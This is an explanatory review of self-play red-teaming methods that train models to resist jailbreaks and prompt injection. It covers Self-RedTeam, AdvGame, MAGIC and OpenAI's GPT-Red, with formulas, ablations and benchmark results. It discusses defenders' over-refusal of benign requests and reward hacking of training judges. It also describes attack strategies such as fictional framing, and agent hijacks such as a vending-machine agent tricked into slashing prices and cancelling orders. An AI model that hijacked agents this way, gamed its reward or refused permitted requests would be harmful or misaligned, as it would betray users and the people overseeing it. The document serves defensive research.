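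In practice, Self-RedTeam's models are far from refusing everything. When La Malfa and colleagues tested them on XSTest's harmless questions, the three Qwen models answered 89% to 97%, two or three percentage points fewer than before training. The incentive to refuse is strongest when the defender can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which may be why Llama over-refused when trained without hidden reasoning.

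The multi-turn experiments in *Reflections and Fragments* also show that benign seeds don't fully prevent over-refusal. Although the training set had 900 benign seeds and 815 malicious ones, the refusal rate on benign WildJailbreak prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Google's Gemma.

### Two roles pulling on the same weights

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns how training proceeds. Reinforcement learning changes the weights along a gradient, the direction that most quickly increases the expected reward. When one set of weights $\theta$ plays both roles, each update adds the two roles' gradients:

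$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets changes the probability of the answer and gives the defender's gradient $g_D$. The second term, including its minus sign, changes the probability of the attack and gives the attacker's gradient $g_A$.

If the defender resists an attack and earns a positive reward, the update makes its answer more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle, without finding stronger ones. If the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Because both roles share the same weights, they expect these changes to conflict and leave the model mediocre at both. They call the result self-consistency, meaning that the model's attacks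 and defences come to match each other and the attacks no longer seriously test the defender.

Part of this argument applies equally to separate models. Any attacker trained by reinforcement learning becomes less likely to repeat attacks that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. What sharing adds is interference between the two gradients. For a small update of size $\eta$, the defender's improvement against an unchanged attacker is approximately

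$$\Delta V\approx\eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+\langle g_D,g_A\rangle\big)$$

The first term is the improvement the defender would make if it had its own weights. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the inner product $\langle g_D,g_A\rangle$ is negative, and the attacker's learning undoes some of the defender's. If the gradients are at right angles, the inner product is zero, and sharing weights doesn't reduce the defender's improvement at this level of approximation. Opposite rewards don't determine the sign of the inner product, because the two roles produce different texts under different instructions, and a large network has enough capacity to learn both.

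*Reflections and Fragments* measures this conflict and presents the result as support for the theory. The cosine between the attacker's and defender's gradients was about −0.005, on a scale where −1 means directly opposed and 0 means at right angles. Chance alone could easily produce a value that far from zero (z = −1.04). If the two gradients were equally large, this much conflict would reduce the defender's improvement by 0.5%. This is weak evidence that the conflict is strong enough to stop learning, although small effects can accumulate over many updates.

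There is better evidence that behavior from one role can carry over into the other. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of outputs from their trained attackers and found that the Llama attacker refused to write the attack 25% of the time. The rate was 7% for the abliterated copy of Llama and about 0.1% or less for all three Qwen models. They attribute the difference to Llama's stronger initial tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker role. Llama's defender still improved substantially, so the attacker must have put some pressure on it. La Malfa and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen, where this problem hardly occurs.

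### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Wen and colleagues had already argued in February 2026 that shared weights lead to conflicting gradients, so they train two complete models in alternation, as AdvGame does. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), by La Malfa and colleagues, needs less memory because it freezes the original model and trains only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role.

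The adapters use a standard technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$ in the frozen model, each role uses

$$W_A=W+B_AC_A,\qquad W_D=W+B_DC_D$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $C$ a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is 16 or 32 in these experiments. A square matrix with 4,096 rows contains about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. La Malfa and colleagues put the total addition at 1% to 3% of the model's size. They keep Self-RedTeam's instructions, seeds, rewards and WildGuard judge.

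With separate adapters, the attacker can affect the defender only through the prompts it writes. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that, in this setup and under a standard smoothness condition, a sufficiently small defender update improves the defender's score against the current attacker. The proof doesn't show that training converges or that the final model is safe. Separate adapters also don't change the set of equilibria in the simplified game, so they don't solve the problem of a defender that always refuses.

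The table gives La Malfa and colleagues' results as percentages. HarmBench is another collection of jailbreaks. The last column is the average over five reasoning and general-knowledge tests.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless questions answered, XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
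| | Self-RedTeam | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| | ABS | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| | ABS | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| | ABS | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

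ABS is clearly better on the smallest model. At 7B and 14B, Self-RedTeam resists WildJailbreak better, while ABS resists DAN better. At 14B, ABS increased the success rate of plain harmful requests from 1.7% to 2.2%, whereas Self-RedTeam reduced it to 0.5%.

Self-RedTeam does much worse in La Malfa and colleagues' tests than in those of its developers, Liu and colleagues. On WildJailbreak, La Malfa and colleagues measured attack success rates of 88.5%, 72.6% and 66.1% for the three model sizes, while Liu and colleagues measured 53.9%, 48.9% and 37.2%. The two groups' figures for the untrained models are much closer. Different checkpoints or test settings could explain the gap, but until someone finds the cause, even the advantage at 3B is uncertain.

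Adapters can also make training unstable. A 7B run with rank-32 adapters was working normally after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100, when the model answered only 3% of XSTest's harmless questions. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically print a string of exclamation marks. The 7B results in the table come from a rank-16 run that stayed stable.

### Contests between the two methods

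La Malfa and colleagues tested the idea of lost pressure more directly by having trained attackers rewrite 100 harmful requests. They sent the rewritten requests to the untrained Qwen model and to the other method's defender. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave substantial harmful help. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
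|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained Qwen | 18 | 9 |
| ABS | Untrained Qwen | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6 | 6 |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17 | 18 |

Against the same untrained model, the ABS attackers succeeded about two to three times as often as Self-RedTeam's, so they are stronger on this test. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from contests between the two methods that Self-RedTeam's defender is more permissive, but it faced the stronger attacker. A fair comparison would test both defenders against the same attacker.

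Factors other than separate gradients could also explain the stronger attacks. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often gave advice on improving a prompt instead of writing one. The 7B attacker wrote coherent attacks, but they were often too short or too direct to disguise the request. They averaged 90 tokens, compared with 251 for ABS.

ABS separates the roles, but it also trains only a small fraction of the weights, while Self-RedTeam trains all of them. Full training seems to have damaged the 3B model more generally, since its score on a common-sense test fell from 70% to 50%, while the ABS model kept its original score. A run with one adapter shared by both roles would show how much of the improvement comes from separation, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report one.

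At 7B, the ABS attacker succeeded against the untrained model 24% of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 9%, yet the two defenders performed about equally well on the fixed tests. This suggests that weak attacks weren't the main thing holding Self-RedTeam's defender back.

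## Separate attackers with their own rewards

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share one set of weights, and the attacker's reward is mostly the defender's with the sign reversed. La Malfa and colleagues separated the weights with adapters but kept the rewards. AdvGame trains two complete models and rewards each for something different. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta describe it in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first posted in December 2025 and published at ICML in 2026. Like La Malfa and colleagues, they object that shared weights let one role's gradients interfere with the other's. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when instructed to is unsafe to use as the defender.

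### Rewarding deception instead of failure

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from any answer that lowers the defender's reward. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. Gibberish is a bad response to both benign and harmful requests, so an attacker that learned to elicit it would give the defender no practice at telling the two kinds of request apart.

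AdvGame's judge looks for one of two qualities. Compliance means directly doing what the seed prompt asks. Deflection means engaging with the user while steering towards safe, related information. On the judge's ten-point scale for deflection, a flat refusal earns 3 to 5 points, a constructive redirection 8 to 10, and unreadable text at most 2. The seed determines which quality each player needs:

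| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Deflection |

Suppose a good response to a harmful seed scores 9 for deflection and 0 for compliance, while gibberish scores 0 for both. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would get −9 for the good response and 0 for gibberish, so it would gain 9 points by causing gibberish. With AdvGame's rewards, the attacker gets 0 for both responses and gains only if the defender mistakes the harmful request for a benign one and complies.

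Self-RedTeam is less exposed to this problem than the argument implies. Its classifier would normally label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, which earns the defender full reward on a benign prompt. On a harmful prompt, gibberish gives both players 0, which is better for the attacker than the −2 it gets for a refusal. Paulus and colleagues didn't train a zero-sum version of AdvGame for comparison, so they haven't shown how much changing the reward contributes.

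In theory, their game has a unique Nash equilibrium because a penalty also keeps each player close to its reference model. The same penalty rules out a strict safety guarantee, because a defender kept close to its reference model can make unsafe answers less likely but can't eliminate them.

### One iteration

Training draws batches of 32 from WildJailbreak's plain harmful and benign requests. The attacker rewrites each request twice, and a judge checks whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning. The defender answers each faithful rewrite twice without seeing the original request, so each request can produce up to four answers.

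For each attack, the judge compares the defender's two answers and picks the one that better deflects a harmful seed or complies with a benign one. The winner and loser become a training pair for the defender. To choose between the two attacks, the judge compares their winning answers by the opposite criterion, so for a harmful seed the better attack is the one that drew the more compliant answer. Because the defender's worse answers are set aside, the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. If only one attack is a faithful rewrite of the seed, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the program skips the seed.

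Both models then learn from their pairs through DPO. The defender's loss is the usual one, with the attack as the prompt. For the attacker, the seed and its label, together written $z$, serve as the prompt, and the attack $x$ serves as the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_A(x_w\mid z)}{\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid z)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_A(x_l\mid z)}{\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid z)}\right)$$

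$x_w$ is the winning attack and $x_l$ is the losing one. $\beta$ is 0.1 for both models. The defender doesn't receive $z$, so it has to infer from the attack alone whether the request is harmful.

The models that write the attacks and answers are not quite the models in training. Each player keeps a moving average of its past weights, and this averaged copy does the writing:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta$$

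Here $\theta$ is the current set of weights and $\bar\theta$ is the average. Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. A decay rate of 0.95 usually means keeping 95% of the old average, but their printed formula keeps only 5%. They also use the averaged models for the final tests.

An AdvGame run could take up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, which is 50 to 100 times the GPU time of a Self-RedTeam run.

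### Results on Qwen and Llama

In the Qwen experiments, both roles started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the 32-billion-parameter version was the judge. Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so its attacker started from an abliterated copy, and the judge was an abliterated 70-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4o scored the safety tests, to guard against results that only reflect quirks of the training judge. The table gives percentages. WildGuardTest is another set of disguised harmful requests, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a model to judge answer quality.

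| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, untrained | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
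| Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless questions answered, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame resists attacks far better than Self-RedTeam but is slightly less compliant. Self-RedTeam's 82.8% on XSTest in the table is much lower than the 96.0% its developers measured, but untrained Qwen scores 82.4% in the same test. The difference must therefore come from how the two groups ran or scored XSTest, not from training that made the model refuse needlessly.

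Llama loses more helpfulness. The share of benign WildJailbreak prompts it answers, which are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, falls from 98.8% to 69.9%. Its XSTest score rises over the same training because XSTest's questions contain alarming words but don't look like jailbreaks. DAN jailbreaks still work 42.0% of the time. Three other defences cut DAN's success rate to 1% or less on the similar Llama3-8B, although one of them, Lifelong Safety Alignment, left the model answering only 11.2% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts.

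Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to Llama's weaker attacker, which can't write benign prompts deceptive enough to teach the defender to tell them from harmful ones. They suggest adding ready-made prompts of this kind but didn't test the idea. Attacker strength can't be the whole explanation, since three versions of AdvGame that began with the same Llama attacker answered between 45.6% and 78.8% of the benign prompts.

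Among attacks that adapt to the defender, AdvGame stops readable ones more reliably than unreadable ones. The success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2% on Qwen and from 42.5% to 9.1% on Llama. GCG, which uses the target's gradients to find strings that are usually meaningless to a person, still succeeded about a quarter of the time on both models. On Qwen, GCG did slightly better against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). AdvGame's attacker has to stay close to an ordinary language model, so its defender never trains on strings like GCG's.

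### Comparing judges and averaged weights

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen. They also replaced DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs per prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average.

| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Arena-Hard |
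|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

Both parts matter more than training the attacker, since a fixed attacker raised WildJailbreak attack success only to 16.6%.

In the instructions Paulus and colleagues publish, the comparing judge reads two answers side by side and scores each out of ten. The alternative judge scores each answer in a separate call, and the program picks the answer with the higher score. The two versions therefore differ mainly in whether the judge sees both answers at once. If the judge is stricter in one call than in the next, the worse answer can score higher, and DPO would then train the defender to favor it.

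Paulus and colleagues also suspect reward hacking. The run with separate marks got higher rewards during training but did worse on the tests. Rewards from different judges aren't directly comparable, so the test results are stronger evidence. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also produced higher training rewards.

These lessons don't fully carry over to GRPO. Averaging the weights raised the GRPO version's WildJailbreak attack success from 22.3% to 55.6%, probably because GRPO works best on the current model's own output, while DPO can learn from pairs written by a slightly different model. The judge that compares responses made the GRPO version safer but less useful, so Paulus and colleagues scored each response separately for their main GRPO results. Even without the comparing judge or averaged weights, that version resisted WildJailbreak better than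 the DPO versions that lacked one of the two, so DPO's advantage depends on both.

### How much usefulness Self-RedTeam costs on Llama

AdvGame's lead in usefulness over Self-RedTeam is largest on Llama, where the two groups' results for Self-RedTeam differ. Liu and colleagues report a modest loss on AlpacaEval 2, while the model Paulus and colleagues trained with the public code loses more than half its score. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues tested the checkpoint trained by Liu and colleagues.

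| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: untrained | 24.7 | 67.5 | 98.4 |
| Full Self-RedTeam | 21.4 | 21.4 | 93.6 |
| Without supervised data | 17.7 | 14.0 | 85.2 |
| Paulus and colleagues: untrained | 29.9 | 58.6 | 98.8 |
| Self-RedTeam, retrained | 13.1 | 11.5 | 72.8 |

The most likely cause is the supervised data, which Liu and colleagues describe as an optional addition. The retrained copy resists attacks better than their full method, but it answers fewer benign requests and writes worse answers. Their own run without the supervised data differs from the full method in the same way. Paulus and colleagues don't state whether they included the data.

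Leaving out the supervised data would explain only part of the gap. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 28% in Liu and colleagues' run without that data and by 56% in the retrained copy. Different training settings or a longer run could account for the rest. The test itself is a less likely cause, because the Qwen checkpoint lost only 1.3 points in Paulus and colleagues' evaluation.

Wen and colleagues also list 21.4 for Self-RedTeam on Llama, but they copied the figure from Self-RedTeam's developers, so it isn't independent confirmation. For now, the comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam is more trustworthy on Qwen than on Llama.

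Shared weights may not have caused the loss either. Llama's scores also fell when it was trained with the GRPO version of AdvGame, which uses separate models and the swapped rewards. They dropped from 29.9% to 18.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 33.6% to 20.7% on Arena-Hard.

### MAGIC: two models in alternation

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC keeps the zero-sum game but gives each player its own model and freezes one while updating the other. When the defender is being trained, the attacker writes one attack per seed and the defender generates several answers. When the attacker is being trained, it generates several attacks from the same seed and the defender answers each. GRPO reinforces the attempts that scored above their group's average.

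The attacker starts with supervised training because models such as Llama often refuse to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues took 8,800 disguised harmful requests covering 20 rewriting techniques and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning that could have led to each one. They added 20,000 disguised benign requests. After further training, the attacker combined techniques it had learned separately, such as role-play and translation.

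On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut WildJailbreak attack success from 70.1% to 19.8% and left the AlpacaEval 2 score almost unchanged, at 33.2% against 33.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 65.9% to 14.7%, and the model still answered 96.8% of the disguised benign requests, far better than AdvGame's 69.9%. This difference fits Paulus and colleagues' explanation, since MAGIC's attacker was trained on many deceptive benign prompts. Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval 2 score fell more, from 38.1% to 31.0%.

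The classifier Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's reward and scored most of its tests, so these results may be inflated. With GPT-4o as judge, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 44.4% to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame reduced it from nearly the same starting rate to 7.2%, so AdvGame's defender is probably stronger, though the two groups may have run PAIR differently. MAGIC also did little against multi-turn attacks, reducing X-Teaming's success rate from 94.9% to 85.4%.

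In MAGIC's ablations, a skilled attacker mainly helped the defender avoid needless refusals. Training on plain harmful requests with no attacker reduced WildJailbreak attack success to 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but the model then answered only 49.6% of disguised benign requests, compared with 96.8%. With an attacker that started without the supervised training, attack success was 8.0% and the model answered 87.6% of the disguised benign requests. Making the defender reason before answering reduced over-refusal on Llama in Self-RedTeam, but in MAGIC it lowered Qwen's XSTest score from 94.5% to 70.0%.

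MAGIC's published rewards penalise or reward a refusal according to the seed's label, but they include no term for keeping the seed's meaning, a gap that AdvGame's faithfulness judge closes. Only the attacker's instructions discourage it from changing that meaning. If it turns a benign seed into a harmful request, the defender scores 0 whether it complies or refuses, instead of the +2 it would get for answering the original.

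### TriPlay-RL: training the judge as well

All of these methods use a fixed judge, which the players may learn to exploit. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge too. Each round updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, all with GRPO. The judge sorts answers into three classes, and the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for safe, useful guidance.

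The judge learns from the attacks and answers that the other two models produce. Several outside models label each example by majority vote, so the standard of safety still comes from fixed models. On a test set of 3,000 answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. The 8-billion-parameter judge went from 54.9% to 64.3% and the smallest from 48.2% to 56.2%, which means the smaller defenders trained on judge's labels that were often wrong.

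After ten rounds, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 defender succeeded 4.6% of the time on JailbreakBench, down from 31.5%, and its scores on mathematics, science and programming tests barely changed. Tan and colleagues didn't run a version with a frozen judge, so it is unknown how much training the judge helped. All of their seed prompts are harmful and they report no test of over-refusal, so the defender's behaviour on benign requests is also unclear.

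Their clearest ablation concerns the attacker, whose reward includes a penalty for resembling its earlier successful attacks. On a diversity scale where higher is more varied, the attacker scored 0.588 when trained with both this penalty and the three-model loop. It scored 0.514 without the penalty, 0.156 without the loop, and 0.004 without either. The attacker trained without either beat a weak Nemotron model 98.2% of the time but succeeded less than 3% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, having settled on a template that worked on one target.

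### AdvGRPO: training the attacker in stages

AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft posted in June 2026, prepares the attacker with a curriculum. The attacker first learns to break a frozen GPT-4.1 with a single prompt. That checkpoint can then learn to attack over conversations of up to three turns, reading the target's reply before writing the next message. Each turn has its own reward, so the attacker learns which message worked, not just whether the whole conversation did.

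The first stages produce strong attackers. With up to five turns, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker jailbroke GPT-4.1 on 91.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 60.0% before training. A Llama model that had been abliterated, meaning its refusals were removed, succeeded on only about 14%, so this change doesn't make a model a good attacker. The result supports Paulus and colleagues' view that their Llama attacker started out weak.

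In joint training, the attacker and defender take turns of ten steps each. The attacker's main reward is

$$R=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

where $a$ measures how closely the answer matches the harmful request, $c$ how harmful it is and $d$ how detailed, each from 0 to 10. The defender gets $1-R$ on harmful requests. An attacker gains nothing from gibberish, since $a$ is then 0, but the defender gets full reward for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one such escape by giving the defender nothing if it answers an English request mostly or partly in a non-Latin script.

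The defenders reported here trained only against single-turn attackers, so their results don't show whether training against multi-turn attackers makes a defender safer. The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using each group's own measurements before and after training.

| Method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Relative reduction | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
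| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 43% | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 88% | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 72% | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 63% | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 75% | 99.2 → 88.8 |

The untrained model's rate varies by 17 points between groups, so small differences between methods mean little. Bullwinkel and colleagues also present AdvGRPO as better than AdvGame on XSTest, with 95.6% against 81.2%. They took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, whose untrained model scored 82.4%, while their own untrained model scored 95.6%. Neither method lowered its untrained model's score by more than about two points.

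The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but one that refused disguised benign requests more often. AdvGRPO does not alter the benign requests it uses in training, so the defender gets no practice with harmless prompts that look like attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the curriculum by training without it, starting joint training from an untrained attacker. Averaged over three runs, WildJailbreak attack success rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. They explain that a weak attacker almost always fails, so the defender has little to learn. The three runs without the curriculum had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, though, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. None of the runs became unstable, which suggests that the erratic GRPO training Paulus and colleagues saw was specific to their setup.

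GRPO did narrow the attacks. The trained attacker almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and two methods for keeping its word choice varied did not broaden its strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this narrowness is why their defenders still complied with about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks.

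## Self-play for AI agents, and its use at OpenAI

The defenders described so far only answer prompts. An agent also searches the web, reads email, edits files and runs programs, often taking many steps to finish one request. The main threat to it is indirect injection, where the attack is placed in a tool response or file that the agent reads. Refusing is no longer a safe default, because the user's own request was legitimate.

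The largest training run of this kind produced GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used to make its GPT-5.6 models more resistant to prompt injection. AgentSafeEvo, a much smaller project from October 2026, gives its attacker more freedom and tests its design choices separately.

### What GPT-Red may change

In each task, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a small set of files, because an attacker that could rewrite everything the agent sees would win easily and teach the defender little. For example, GPT-Red might replace a single result when the agent is searching the web, or edit a downloaded market report when the agent is making slides. It can't change the user's standing instructions to the agent or the way the search tool works.

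GPT-Red also receives only part of the task, typically the user's latest message and the original version of the item it will alter. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it can test a limited number of attacks on the defender. After a test, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. An outside attacker targeting a commercial product would not normally have those probabilities, so they give GPT-Red an advantage.

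A mix of ordinary programs and language models checks that each attack obeys the rules. These rules may require, for example, that the altered text keep the tool's output format or stay under a certain length. An invalid attack receives a reward of 0. Without this check, the attacker could raise its reward by editing things that no real adversary controls.

GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, where the check instead rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. It also rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

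### Trying an attack before submitting it

Self-RedTeam's attacker writes one prompt and receives only a reward as feedback. GPT-Red can test and revise its attacks, as a human red-teamer would. It has a terminal for writing files and running code, and a tool for testing a draft attack on the defender. The tool inserts the draft at the assigned place, lets the defender continue its task, and returns a record of the defender's actions with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the draft or write a program that produces many variants. It submits a final version when it decides the draft is ready or runs out of time.

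Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this feedback with an attacker that had no special training. They gave it the same number of defender queries whether its attempts were independent or it could use each result to improve the next attempt. It succeeded more often when it could learn from results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

### The training loop

The attacker and the defenders both start as models that can already reason well. Each iteration then has six steps:

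1. The program picks a task, a defender, and the place where the attack will go, usually a tool call.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data or delete a directory.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid.
5. It inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
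6. It scores both players, and reinforcement learning updates both.

OpenAI makes most of these tasks by converting ones it already uses to train ordinary abilities, including web research, email, calendars and programming, so the supply of attack scenarios grows as it adds ordinary training tasks. Some attacks are pictures, which GPT-Red produces with an image generator. If an attack picture replaces one that the agent needs, it must still contain the facts required to answer the user.

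The rewards for agent tasks are usually not zero-sum, because the defender must also complete the user's task. If the defender notices an injection and abandons the task, both players fail. Direct injections are simpler, because the defender's whole task is to keep obeying the developer's instruction. A program can often check this, and one player's success is usually the other's failure.

Wallace and colleagues studied how the attacker and defender changed during training in smaller runs on direct injections. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Complex attacks appeared later than simple ones. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just adapting to its latest opponent. The defenders also became more robust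 than those trained against frozen attackers.

### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up repeating one narrow kind of attack. Perez and colleagues saw the same problem in 2022, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues in AdvGRPO. To fix this, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that resist different kinds of attack. If no single attack works on all of them, the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses.

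To see whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which indicates that the attacker had adapted them to particular opponents. When the defenders were not allowed to learn during training, the attacker did well mainly against the one it had trained on and was more likely to settle on one strategy.

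For the full run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve the model's honesty and abilities such as following instructions. The run used roughly as much computing power as the whole reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Self-RedTeam's runs took a few hours on four processors.

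### GPT-Red against earlier models and human attackers

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on versions of GPT it had not trained against. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to the July 15 announcement by Wallace and colleagues.

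Training accounts for only part of that lead. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as people. Its success rate rose substantially when it could test drafts on the defender, though it stayed below GPT-Red's. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

Two further tests put GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings. In the first, it practised on a simulation and then attacked a real AI agent from the company Andon Labs, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In the second test, GPT-Red tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools kept up with GPT-Red on the easy scenarios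 but stopped making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-Red continued to advance.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red through self-play before including its attacks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a fixed attacker and was not one of GPT-Red's self-play opponents. The attacking and defending models adapt to each other mainly from one generation to the next. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

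Keeping the attacker separate also means the public never gets a model with GPT-Red's attack training, so Paulus and colleagues' concern about using one model for both roles does not apply.

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the strongest. Its results depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI tests:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% |
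| GPT-Red's indirect injections in scenarios like the competition's (Sol) | 3.77% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| Strong attacks, datasets and task types held out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

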